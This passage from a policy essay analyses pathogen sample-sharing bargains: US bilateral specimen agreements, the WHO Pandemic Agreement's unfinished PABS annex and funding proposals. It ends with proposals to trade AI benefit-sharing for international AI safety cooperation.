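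The United States has begun arranging its own access to samples. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, and his administration then dismantled the US Agency for International Development. In September 2025 it published a global health strategy based on agreements with individual countries. The agreements are five-year plans under which American aid gradually falls while the partner government spends more on health, according to *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), a tracker by the American health research organisation KFF.

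Fifteen countries had signed health agreements with the United States by January 2026. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36, from Kenya in December 2025 to Zambia in October 2026. The United States handles sample sharing in separate specimen-sharing agreements, which not all of these countries have signed. Public Citizen's analysis in July found that at least 11 countries, all in Africa, had signed one. Kenya and Tanzania reportedly had not, and Kenyan officials said they had agreed to test outbreak samples jointly instead.

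Nigeria's agreement, the U.S. Department of State's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), took effect on 18 January 2026. It covers new diseases that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and applies to both samples and sequence data. Its main terms are:

- Nigeria must begin sharing within five days of an American request, unless the two governments agree on another schedule.
- The United States may pass the samples to American companies and other organisations that can develop tests, vaccines or treatments, and must tell Nigeria when it does.
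- If one of these products comes "primarily" from Nigerian material, the United States will help Nigeria to get priority access, subject to available funds and American law.
- The United States will also help to arrange donations, if necessary by taking the money from the aid it has already planned for Nigeria.
- If Nigeria does not share as agreed, the United States may change or end that aid, after consulting Nigeria.

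The promise of benefits is much weaker than in the flu contracts, under which a company commits a percentage of its production. Nigeria is not guaranteed any number of doses, and it may have to pay for any it receives out of its own aid budget. The word "primarily" also weakens the promise. Public Citizen points out that developers often combine material from several countries, so the United States could argue that no single country was the main source. The two governments can settle disputes only by talking to each other, and if Nigeria ends the agreement, the United States may keep using what it has already received.

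Nigeria still got better terms than the standard text offers. The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), headed "not for public disclosure", places a partner country's requests "immediately behind the U.S. Government's domestic need", according to Bass's *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement*. In a severe pandemic, that need could absorb American production for months. Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique all gained the right to know who receives their samples. But they also dropped a limit of ten outside recipients, so the United States may pass their samples to any number of organisations.

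### Washington's reasons and the critics' fears

The American government presents the specimen agreements as a way to get samples quickly, so it can respond to outbreaks and develop tests and treatments. Other countries could benefit from that work too. The United States has left WHO, so it also has an interest in a supply of samples that does not depend on WHO's rules. The government says it wants partner countries in the wider health agreements to build "more resilient and durable health systems" and to rely less on American money.

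A promise to start sharing within five days improves surveillance if countries keep it. Under the PIP Framework, which covers only flu, governments are supposed to share viruses rapidly but have no comparable deadline.

Critics think the agreements will create a different kind of dependence. Morich and colleagues report concern among experts that countries tied to American funding and laboratory arrangements will be less free to share data with regional networks or WHO. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025), a brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, urges African governments to refuse the specimen terms and respond as a region. Michel Kazatchkine, a member of an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, told WHO negotiators that the deals "will undermine the multilateral system", according to Devex's *US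 template for bilateral health deals bypasses WHO pandemic negotiations*.

Nigeria's signed agreement runs for five years and can be renewed for another five if both sides agree. Devex had also warned that the template would commit countries for decades, which was too pessimistic in Nigeria's case.

Evidence from the countries that refused is mixed on how much pressure they faced. Zimbabwe rejected its health deal in February 2026, partly over the demands for data and samples. A government spokesperson said the country would be supplying raw materials "without any assurance that the end products would be accessible to our people", a complaint similar to Indonesia's in 2007. In September the United States announced it had ended all health aid to Zimbabwe. Namibia reportedly rejected some of the same clauses, and the United States is phasing out money for its HIV programme, but neither government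 has publicly linked the phase-out to the rejection.

Zambia got better terms in its revised agreement, which has no specimen-sharing conditions. Its health minister said the United States would still provide $1.5 billion over five years (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*). A country can evidently refuse to promise samples and keep its aid, but a government that depends on American HIV medicines would take a serious risk by counting on that.

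### How a bilateral offer changes the multilateral deal

American aid to Zambia comes to about $300 million a year. The Partnership Contribution has provided an average of no more than about $4 million per supported country since 2012. The two sums buy different things, since much of the American money keeps existing health services running, but a finance minister comparing them would readily choose to protect the American aid.

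In the earlier formula, pB + S ≥ C + O, a better bilateral offer raises the outside option, O. With the same invented numbers as before (B = 100, S = 10 and C = 20), and assuming that a country must give up its bilateral deal to join the multilateral one, the chance of delivery, p, must rise too:

| Value of the outside option, O | Lowest chance of delivery at which the country joins |
|---|---|
| 30 | 40% |
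| 60 | 70% |
| 90 | 100% |
| Above 90 | It does not join, however reliable the promise |

A bilateral offer also has an advantage in timing, because the aid arrives every year while the vaccine arrives only in a pandemic. But Washington can withdraw the aid, as Zimbabwe found, and plans to reduce it anyway. A government that expected this would give O a lower value than the announced amount.

Many countries would prefer to accept both deals, and Nigeria's agreement does not stop it from sending the same samples to WHO. Nigeria can therefore join WHO's system without losing aid, but bilateral deals could still reduce B, the promised benefits. American companies could receive samples from their own government without signing anything with WHO, which would leave WHO with fewer promises of vaccine to distribute. If this halved B to 50 while O stayed at 30, the required chance of delivery would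 double from 40% to 80%.

Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* makes a similar point about the fees and contracts that negotiators want to impose on manufacturers under the Pandemic Agreement. There could also be a direct legal conflict if the new system bars laboratories from giving samples to any company without a WHO contract, because Nigeria has already consented to the United States passing samples to American companies. Nigeria has also affirmed that no multilateral arrangement will "prejudice its compliance" with that agreement.

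All seven countries whose specimen agreements Public Citizen examined belong to the African bloc negotiating for stronger terms at WHO. Each may gain from its own deal while weakening the group's position. Public Citizen suggests they could limit the damage by always sharing through common databases, an option it finds in the American agreements. In Nigeria's text, however, this option covers only sequence data and applies "if requested by the U.S. Government", so Nigeria cannot choose it on its own.

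### Charging for something companies cannot get elsewhere

Love concludes that companies' obligation to share should depend on access to markets rather than access to viruses. He proposes that governments let a company sell its pandemic products in their countries only if it has a contract with WHO to share some of them. The company would owe vaccine whether it had used a WHO sample, a public sequence or a virus from an American laboratory. A company that can get a virus from another source still has no substitute for the French or Brazilian market.

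This would close several of the gaps, but only if governments with large markets are willing to use access to them as leverage. Love acknowledges that some governments do not want to enforce such a rule, or doubt that others would. The United States, the largest drug market, is outside the negotiations. A government facing a pandemic would also have to threaten to keep a vaccine from its own people until the manufacturer signed. Companies might not believe the threat unless the government had required the contracts well in advance.

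Providers can still get something in return for access to a virus when companies need a steady supply from a single source, as flu vaccine makers do. But a bargain that links access to benefits lasts only while what is traded cannot be copied or bought elsewhere, so a single published sequence or one government's separate deal may be enough to end it.

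## The 2025 Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

Flu vaccine makers need WHO's network every year, but WHO has no comparable hold over companies that might one day make vaccines against other diseases. After COVID-19, governments tried to extend the exchange of viruses for vaccines to those diseases anyway. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty of 35 articles. Article 12 establishes a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system but leaves most of the working rules to an annex. By December 2026 governments had held nine rounds of talks on the annex without agreeing on it, and no country can sign the treaty until they do.

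### What Article 12 settles

The adopted text (WHO 2025, resolution WHA78.1) commits governments to share dangerous pathogens quickly and, "on an equal footing", to share the resulting benefits quickly and fairly. It covers sequence data as well as physical samples, which in principle closes the gap in the flu contracts.

The firmest promise applies in a "pandemic emergency", meaning an outbreak that is spreading widely, or probably will, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies. Each "participating manufacturer" of vaccines, medicines or tests must then give WHO rapid access to part of its real-time production, under a binding contract signed with WHO:

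- The target is 20% of production.
- At least 10% must be a donation.
- The company reserves the rest for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for its "nature and capacity".

A company that made 100 million doses would donate at least 10 million and reserve up to 10 million more. The minimum donation alone would match the total commitment in the usual flu contract, which is 10%. WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need. As with flu, a country's share would not depend on whether it had sent the pathogen.

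Article 12 does not oblige any company to take part, and a footnote leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If the companies that joined made half the world's supply of a vaccine, 20% of their output would be only 10% of the total.

The treaty also requires much less for outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic. For a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's older and broader category of alert, the annex only has to include "options" for access to products. Article 12 does not apply the 10% minimum to these emergencies, although some news reports say it does, so a country with an Ebola or mpox outbreak would not be guaranteed any percentage of the products. WHO declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and only swine flu and COVID-19 became pandemics.

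The remaining provisions are mostly instructions for the negotiators. The annex must provide for yearly payments, but Article 12 does not specify the amount or who pays. It must include options for training, licences and technology transfer. It must also deal with both "traceability measures and open access to data", which are hard to combine because a database that anyone can use anonymously cannot record who used it. All parts of the system must start "simultaneously", so that countries do not begin sharing pathogens before the benefits are in place.

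Researchers would also benefit, because governments are to stop applying national access laws that conflict with the system once it is running. Common rules like these might have spared Brazil and the United States from having to hold talks over Zika samples.

### Why the whole treaty has to wait

Under Article 31, governments can sign the treaty only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. Daniela Morich, in her section on the talks in the collection by Morich and colleagues, calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group that supports developing countries in the talks, says the legal reason is that the annex counts as an integral part of the treaty. Without it, governments would be signing an incomplete text. Once open for signature, the treaty takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth country ratifies it, which could take years, according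 to Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*.

The rule also delays duties that have little to do with sharing samples. Article 4 requires each country to strengthen disease surveillance and adopt plans for preventing outbreaks. The plans are to cover the spread of viruses from animals to people, early detection in local communities, infection control in clinics, and safety in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Article 5 adds duties to protect human, animal and environmental health together. Other articles would create a supply network for pandemic products and require governments to set policies on access to products developed with public research money.

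The WHO resolution urges governments to take the relevant measures "on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic comes first. They would still have to report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which are already in force.

Prevention and benefit-sharing are tied together because they suit different countries. The European Union pressed for strong prevention duties during the treaty negotiations, while many developing countries worried about the cost. A country that monitors its farms, markets and forests for new viruses protects people everywhere, but it pays for most of the work itself. Vaccines and technology from the PABS system are a large part of what it would get in return. If the treaty could take effect without the annex, a poorer country that joined would have to start surveillance immediately, with only a promise of further talks about vaccines. Countries that sent flu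 viruses abroad before 2011 were in much the same position.

The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, thinks this protection is not worth the delay it causes. He told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the whole agreement "is kept hostage by this annex" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). At the time, the Democratic Republic of Congo was fighting the fastest Ebola outbreak on record, and mpox had returned. Better surveillance and safer laboratories would help in such outbreaks whatever governments decide about vaccine contracts. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports a similar concern about delay from someone who shaped the original agreement.

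The delay probably does less harm than the word "hostage" suggests. The prevention duties apply "subject to the availability of resources" and allow for national circumstances, so a poor country could do little more than it does now and still comply. Governments can also inspect their own poultry farms without a treaty. The main harm is the loss of outside pressure and support that might have persuaded reluctant governments to do more.

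But the same weakness limits what developing countries gain from the link. Delaying the prevention duties gives them leverage only if richer countries want those duties enough to make concessions on vaccines. So far, the European Union has not wanted them enough to accept the contracts developing countries are asking for.

### From 17 proposals to a missed deadline

The Assembly asked an Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG), open to all WHO members, to write the annex by May 2026. In August 2025 governments submitted 17 proposals that reflected the views of about 100 countries. Morich reports that the two sides disagreed sharply from the start. Developing countries wanted compulsory benefit-sharing, a record of who used each pathogen, and a strong role for WHO. High-income countries wanted to keep sequence data open and preferred voluntary, flexible commitments from companies.

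Developing countries negotiate mainly through two blocs. The Africa Group is the 47 countries in WHO's African region, and it usually speaks for a few of their neighbours as well. The Group for Equity has 33 members from several regions, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Together the two blocs represent more than 80 countries and about three-quarters of the world's people. The countries' interests are not identical, because China and India have large vaccine industries that would owe benefits under the same contracts.

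In October 2025 the six officials who steer the working group produced a first draft of seven pages. Many delegations thought it left out their proposals, so they added them at the November and December meetings, and the draft grew to 37 pages. Negotiators found common ground only on a few preliminary points about governance, mainly that the treaty's members would oversee the system and an advisory group would support them. In January 2026 they made some progress on defining a "pathogen with pandemic potential", but they had still not seriously discussed who would pay.

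Negotiators spent part of the spring arguing over how the text was drafted. On 9 March the officials issued a version without most of the square brackets that mark disputed wording. According to the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, this version made the sides look closer than they were because it replaced the provisions they disagreed about most, including how much companies should pay, with general phrases. Developing countries insisted on returning to the earlier text, which still showed their proposals. The working group met again at the end of April but did not finish.

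On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year and stated that their task includes "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder (2026) argues that this wording leaves less room for a system based on voluntary commitments (*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung). The Assembly could have held a special session at the end of 2026 if the talks had gone well, though negotiators already considered that unlikely. In June an open letter from Geneva and Brasília urged heads of government to help finish the work (allAfrica, *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations*, 2026).

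### Two models for samples and data

At the July 2026 meeting, negotiators could for the first time compare two complete designs, the "federated model" proposed by the Africa Group and the "hybrid model" proposed by the European Union.

Both would use a network of existing laboratories that WHO coordinates, along with sequence databases that it recognises. A national laboratory might analyse a new virus and then pass a sample to a specialised one elsewhere, under a binding agreement on its use, safe handling and onward transfer. Each sample would receive a permanent identifier, which any sequence made from it would also carry. If a sequence from a Ghanaian patient later appeared in a company's application to a drug regulator, officials could trace it back to Ghana. The identifier would provide evidence if a contract required the company to give something in return, but would not itself create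 that obligation.

The main differences concern control and timing:

| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and data | The countries that supply them, or regional institutions, with no central store | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| Who may see the data | Users who have accepted a data access agreement; manufacturers also need a contract with WHO | Depends on the route, with open databases among the options |
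| When duties to share benefits begin | Before a manufacturer gets access | Later, depending on the user and the use |

Suppose a small vaccine company in Lyon wants the sequence of a new virus from Ghana. Under the federated model, it would have to accept the terms of the Ghanaian or regional institution that held the data, and sign a contract with WHO about future products, before it could see the sequence. Under the hybrid model, it could probably download the sequence from an open database and start work that afternoon. It would take on obligations later, most likely when its research became commercial. The two sides disagree most about that later stage, and the European Union has not settled every detail of it.

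A company can commit to sharing benefits before it has to pay anything. In December 2025 the two developing-country blocs submitted draft contracts under which companies would pay up to 1.5% of gross revenue from each product that used the shared material. The company in Lyon would accept that obligation at the start but pay nothing until it had sales. It would owe up to $15 million on a vaccine that earned $1 billion in a year.

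Each design has a weakness that the other partly avoids. The federated model works only as long as no laboratory outside the system publishes a nearly identical sequence. The hybrid model depends on companies coming back to sign after they have got what they needed, and a company that has already designed its vaccine has little reason to negotiate generously.

### Contracts, openness and research costs

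Article 12 requires binding contracts, and the dispute is over when they should apply and how much of their wording the annex should fix. Developing countries want complete contracts in the annex. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum terms, from which WHO would negotiate an agreement with each manufacturer. Buder finds binding contracts in both models. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) therefore oversimplifies in reporting that the European Union opposes the standard contracts that most regional groups demanded in September.

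Developing countries want the terms settled early because they expect to have little bargaining power once a pandemic begins. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, said benefits should not depend on "ad hoc negotiations" when need is greatest. Zampetti calls this a "transactional approach" and thinks it is unsuited to getting good results. Indonesia, whose refusal to share H5N1 samples led to the first such contracts, replied on behalf of the Group for Equity that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

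The European Union and other industrialised countries object mainly to imposing all the obligations on everyone from the earliest stage of research. A university studying how a virus enters cells may never make a product, and a small company may have to hire lawyers before it knows whether its idea works. Buder reports that these countries argue scientists and companies will bypass the system if joining it is too burdensome.

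The 1.5% payment is a weak example of this problem, because a company with no sales would owe nothing. The draft contracts would also ban patents on anything developed from the shared materials or data, which could deter investors much more, because a start-up often has little to show them except its patents. The flu contracts generally let companies patent their products. The South Centre suggests letting companies keep their patents if they give WHO a free licence that it could pass on to manufacturers in developing countries. That would still worry investors, though less than a ban.

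The draft contracts would also give WHO a claim on 20% of production at not-for-profit prices in the lesser emergencies for which Article 12 requires only options. Developing countries have the better argument here, because most serious outbreaks never become pandemics, yet the countries that have them are still asked to share samples.

High-income countries want researchers everywhere to be able to use sequence data without delay. Supporters of registration answer that conditions on access are already common. The South Centre cites GISAID and a European archive of human genetic data as examples. It also argues that an "open route" without registration would make benefit-sharing unenforceable, because nobody would know who had used a sequence or for what purpose. A draft rule requiring companies to declare when their research turned commercial would depend on their honesty.

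In November, Pakistan's delegate answered the claim that companies can find sequences anyway by saying that "availability somewhere" is not the same as lawful and traceable access under an agreed framework. A large manufacturer may pay something for legal certainty, especially if regulators start asking where its data came from. But the biodiversity convention's Cali Fund has raised almost nothing from companies that can legally use data for free, so legal certainty alone probably won't persuade companies to pay.

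Adam Strobeyko, the lawyer who studied the flu contracts for the collection by Morich and colleagues, proposes fixing the terms on disputes, liability and force majeure for everyone while leaving some flexibility in the benefits. His draft rules would prevent a company from citing the pandemic as an excuse for not delivering, which some flu contracts may allow. Governments could agree on these principles now and let lawyers write the detailed clauses later. He doubts that WHO could regularly take large companies to court, and would rely more on suspending access to samples for companies that break their contracts. That threat would be strongest against companies that expect to need more samples.

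### The autumn 2026 meetings

In September negotiators worked on questions that come before any contract, including which pathogens the system covers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account for Third World Network, reports that they moved toward using both a list of known pathogens and a set of criteria for new ones. Most developed countries wanted the definition to "include" these two groups, which would leave room for others. Many developing countries wanted it to be "comprised of" them, so that everyone would know in advance which pathogens create obligations.

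The choice affects the bargain because a wider definition means more sharing. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause epidemics but were unwilling to promise products before an epidemic became a pandemic. A delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that as long as this continued, "we will not be able to take obligations to share".

Someone must also decide whether a particular virus fits the definition. Gian Luca Burci, a lawyer who wrote another section of the collection by Morich and colleagues, points out that two laboratories might disagree and one might refuse to share. He suggests that WHO make the final decision, with advice from the new advisory group.

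Governments also broadly agreed that a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO, make the sample and sequence available through designated institutions, and attach identifiers to both. They did not agree that it would be legally required to do so. Developed countries proposed notification within 24 hours of identification. Others replied that a virus found in bats in a remote cave may pose no immediate danger to people, and that they should be able to assess the risk first. The European Union worries that a government could use such an assessment as a reason not to report the pathogen.

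There are good reasons both for and against a strict reporting deadline. It would burden a country that searches hard for new viruses, because that country would have more to report and perhaps more travel bans to fear. But a loose rule would let a government withhold a discovery for months.

The ninth meeting ran from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the last stage of the treaty talks, joined Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes as co-chair. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that they did "not need to design a perfect system for all time", according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Speaking for the Africa Group, Algeria replied that countries would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". That phrase closely resembles the title of Rourke's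 critique of the flu contracts.

Da Silva Nunes said afterwards that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, and Amprou called the talks "remarkably constructive", according to News.at's German-language report *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators had concentrated on how to distribute benefits in a legally binding system and on what laboratories would do. Chairs usually speak well of difficult negotiations, and neither announced an agreement on any disputed provision. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the new deadline, the Assembly of May 2027. Governments plan to meet again in January, February and March.

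### Doubts about the treaty itself

Some governments may have sound reasons not to hurry, so the stalemate is not necessarily a failure of diplomacy. When an Assembly committee voted on the treaty in May 2025, 124 countries were in favour, none were against, and 11 abstained, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*. Third World Network records that some countries disagreed with the content of the agreement. In September 2026, several delegations told the group that, given the stakes, they saw no reason to rush.

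The treaty does little to prevent export bans, which is the greatest source of doubt for a country without a vaccine industry. Its members only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary, and they "should avoid" stockpiling far more than they need. A dispute over whether a government has broken the treaty goes to arbitration only if both governments agree, and the body that will monitor compliance must be "non-punitive". A government could therefore hold back vaccine that its companies owe to WHO and face little more than criticism.

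Countries with vaccine factories may have the opposite concern, that a treaty could restrict what they do for their own people in an emergency. The text does much to reassure them by denying WHO any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, and by letting a country leave with a year's notice once it has been a member for two years. But each such reassurance makes the promise less valuable to the countries that depend on it.

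These doubts are a better reason to draft the annex carefully than to leave it unfinished. Without it, poorer countries have no claim on vaccines against anything except flu, and even an unreliable claim on 20% of production would be an improvement. Waiting makes more sense for a government that thinks it would give up something valuable by promising to share, but a country that already publishes its sequences freely would give up very little.

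Some countries might also do better by going ahead without the rest. In Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2026), two health security strategists urge African governments to form a coalition with partners that share their aims. A smaller group could agree more easily, but it would have less to offer manufacturers and would need to include at least some of the countries where those manufacturers are based.

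### Waiting until enough manufacturers have signed

The South Centre proposes that countries' duty to share pathogens begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers have signed contracts with WHO. This would let countries join the treaty without having to share samples before the system had vaccines to offer.

The idea follows from the rule in Article 12 that all parts of the system must start together. An earlier draft of the annex included such a minimum in brackets, but the March 2026 text dropped it. The South Centre warns that under that text, countries would have to share pathogens from the day the annex took effect, even if no manufacturer had joined. Treaties often set a similar threshold for governments, and this one needs 60 ratifications before it binds anyone. The proposal would also apply a threshold to commitments from companies.

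A required share of production capacity would work better than a required number of companies, because ten small makers of test kits could meet a ten-manufacturer requirement and supply no vaccine. If companies with 60% of the world's capacity signed and each committed 20% of its output, WHO could expect about 12% of total output. This test would be easy to pass for flu, since most of the industry is already under contract. It would be harder to apply to an unknown disease, because nobody can say in advance who will make the successful vaccine; Moderna, for example, had never brought a product to market before COVID-19.

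Companies could also stop the system from starting by refusing to sign. Some might prefer that outcome, particularly if they could get sequences for free in the meantime. Their governments would then have to decide how much they wanted reliable access to pathogens. The South Centre therefore also wants the annex to require governments to make commercial users in their countries sign WHO contracts, and to enforce those contracts. It complains that the March draft gave governments binding duties to share but no duties to secure the benefits.

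With that addition, the minimum would be a serious safeguard. Governments that support fairness in general terms would have a specific task, getting their own companies to sign, and other countries could check whether they had done so before promising any samples. Even with signed contracts, a factory's home government could still ban exports, and by then other countries would already be obliged to share.

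### Government money before a pandemic

In the collection by Morich and colleagues, Suerie Moon starts from the same timing problem. Countries will probably begin sharing samples and data before they receive any products or royalties, and they have little reason to trust that these will follow. She proposes that governments pay for the system from the beginning.

Moon suggests that companies could contribute early on through a yearly subscription for unlimited access or separate charges for particular materials and data. Royalties could follow if a product sold well. But she does not expect these payments, or a levy on sales like the one for flu, to be enough at the start.

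She therefore wants compulsory contributions from governments, scaled by the size of their economies. Her example is a hypothetical system that costs $100 million a year. The table first divides the bill by each group's share of world income, as she does, and then shows roughly what the two richer groups would owe if they paid for everything in the same proportions:

| Countries | Cost if every group pays | Cost if only the richer groups pay |
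|---|---|---|
| High-income | $64.7 million | $70 million |
| Upper-middle-income | $27.5 million | $30 million |
| Lower-middle-income | $7.1 million | Nothing |
| Low-income | $0.4 million | Nothing |

Low-income countries would pay less than half a million dollars in total. Moon still sees a reason to include them, since a fund that everyone pays into looks less like charity. As an alternative, she suggests asking only the two richer groups to pay.

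These are small sums for most governments, but $100 million would be about three times what flu manufacturers pay WHO each year. Moon would take the money from defence or general health budgets instead of foreign aid, which many rich countries have been cutting. She compares it to an insurance premium that also makes the disaster less likely. The comparison is reasonable, but insurance normally covers only those who pay, and a country that paid nothing would still benefit when others detected an outbreak early. The United States, which has left WHO, produces about a quarter of the world's income. If it did not contribute, other countries would have to find roughly $25 million more or accept a smaller budget.

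Moon cites the High Seas Treaty as a precedent. The treaty protects marine life in waters outside any country's control and took effect in January 2026. Its members agreed to make compulsory yearly payments into a special fund, in amounts they will set together. They are later to add payments from those who profit from marine genetic resources and related sequence data, perhaps through royalties or user fees. Governments have already accepted the principle of paying first and collecting from users later.

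The high seas treaty is too new to show how much its contributors will pay. Its task was also easier, since no country owns the organisms of the high seas and none can refuse to hand them over. A PABS fund would have to be attractive to governments that can withhold their samples, some of which already receive far more from Washington.

Public money would still ease two of the main disputes. It would let small companies and universities start research without an early fee, which answers part of the European Union's objection. It would also give developing countries laboratories and training every year, whether or not a pandemic came. It would not give them priority access to vaccines, so they would need the manufacturers' contracts as well. Moon wants the annex to contain the commitment to pay. If governments left the funding to a later conference, countries would once again have to start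 sharing pathogens without a guarantee of receiving it.

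## Proposals to trade AI benefits for safety cooperation

Proposals for countries to accept AI safety rules in return for a share of the gains from AI exist mainly in essays, research papers and draft agreements that researchers have written for governments to consider. Governments negotiating the equivalent bargain over pathogens have a treaty text and a deadline.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains. It identifies three motives, the first two of which are unrelated to trading benefits for safety cooperation. The first is growth in poorer countries, which AI could bypass or even harm if automation removes their advantage in labour-intensive work. The second is self-determination, since a country that runs its public services on foreign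 AI has little say over how the technology develops. The third is geopolitics, because governments can use AI benefits to win allies and customers, or to persuade other countries to adopt safety standards.

### Paying countries to accept safety rules

The safety trade falls under geopolitics. All countries may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each may prefer to ignore them, especially if it fears they will hold back its own AI industry. Dennis and colleagues suggest changing this incentive by "tying access to benefits to compliance with safety protocols". A country that broke the rules, or never joined, would miss out on benefits it wanted.

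Sharing benefits might also discourage countries from racing each other. A government that expects the winner to keep everything may cut corners on safety to win. If it could count on a share of the leader's gains, it would have less reason to risk rushing its own programme. However, the effect depends on what the leader shares. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) which suggests that sharing technology can intensify a race, because a country that was too far behind to compete may decide to try once the gap narrows. Sharing profits is less likely to have this effect, although a government could spend the money on chips.

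Countries have reason to share some benefits without a bargain, because sharing them protects the giver too. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. AI tools that defend against cyberattacks or detect outbreaks could be shared for the same reason, since an attack or epidemic that one country stops will not reach its neighbours.

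### Computing power, access or money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms of benefit-sharing. The first is sharing the resources developers need, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool computers, as several countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. One resource is often of little use without the others, because a cluster of chips needs engineers and steady electricity.

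The second form is access to finished AI systems, through subsidies, lower prices or models that anyone can download. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, so even a free subscription would not have reached them.

The third form is money, which countries can spend on whatever they need most. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

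For a safety bargain, it matters a great deal whether the provider can take the benefit back:

| Benefit | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's own servers | Yes, at any time |
| Cloud computing | Yes, at any time |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Only with difficulty, unless they can be disabled remotely |
| A downloadable model | No |
| Money already paid | Rarely |

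The provider will prefer the benefits at the top of the table, because it can withdraw them from a country that breaks the safety rules. The recipient has good reason to prefer those at the bottom. If its hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign model, the provider could threaten to switch the model off over an unrelated trade dispute. Paying in yearly instalments would be a compromise. The provider could not recover money it had already paid but could stop the next instalment, so neither side would have more than a year's payment at stake.

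### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues also list five problems that could affect any form of benefit-sharing. One is that it may be unnecessary, because companies are already spreading AI widely. By early 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and developers in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2. Heavy use was still expensive for many people. Moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person, but prices were falling fast. A country that can soon buy good AI cheaply will not accept intrusive inspections to get it.

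Benefit-sharing may also cost more than governments are willing to pay. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. Poorer countries therefore have reason to doubt a new promise of AI money.

The third difficulty is that wider access could help people build weapons or add competitors to the AI race. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a model on their own servers and monitoring its use, and cloud companies can check that customers are not training dangerous systems. The fourth difficulty is that leading countries treat advanced AI as a strategic asset. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national power.

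The last difficulty is coercion. A powerful country could impose new export controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. The recipient would then have to make concessions to get something it could previously buy on the open market.

These problems leave few benefits that could be traded for safety cooperation. Widely available AI has little bargaining value, and leading countries are reluctant to part with the chips and models that others want most. A useful offer has to give a country something better than it can buy for itself, but not the means to cause the harm the agreement is supposed to prevent.

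### "Chips for Peace"

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" is modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. A group of countries, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI development at home and keep non-members from obtaining high-risk AI. Members would share benefits with one another to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" (quoted in Justen 2024, *Sharing the AI Windfall*).

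A government deciding whether to join would compare those burdens with the benefits reserved for members. The burdens would be light for a country with no advanced AI developers, so modest benefits might be enough to persuade it. Its membership would be useful even though it would not be about to build a dangerous system anyway. If it stayed out, a developer could move there to avoid the club's rules, or smugglers could route chips through it to other non-members. A country with a serious AI programme would have much more to give up and would probably ask for much more in return.

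Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace as a model when they discuss grand bargains that have succeeded in other fields. But Justen warns that it may have helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons by spreading nuclear technology.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen distinguishes between the benefits and the power that the United States could share. Sharing benefits, such as aid, medical technology or monitored use of an American model, leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged. Sharing power makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. The United States would share power if it handed over the weights of its best models (the numbers that make up a trained system), supplied offensive military technology, or gave another government a veto over American development and use of AI. Justen acknowledges that the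 line is blurred, because a large enough irreversible payment also shifts power.

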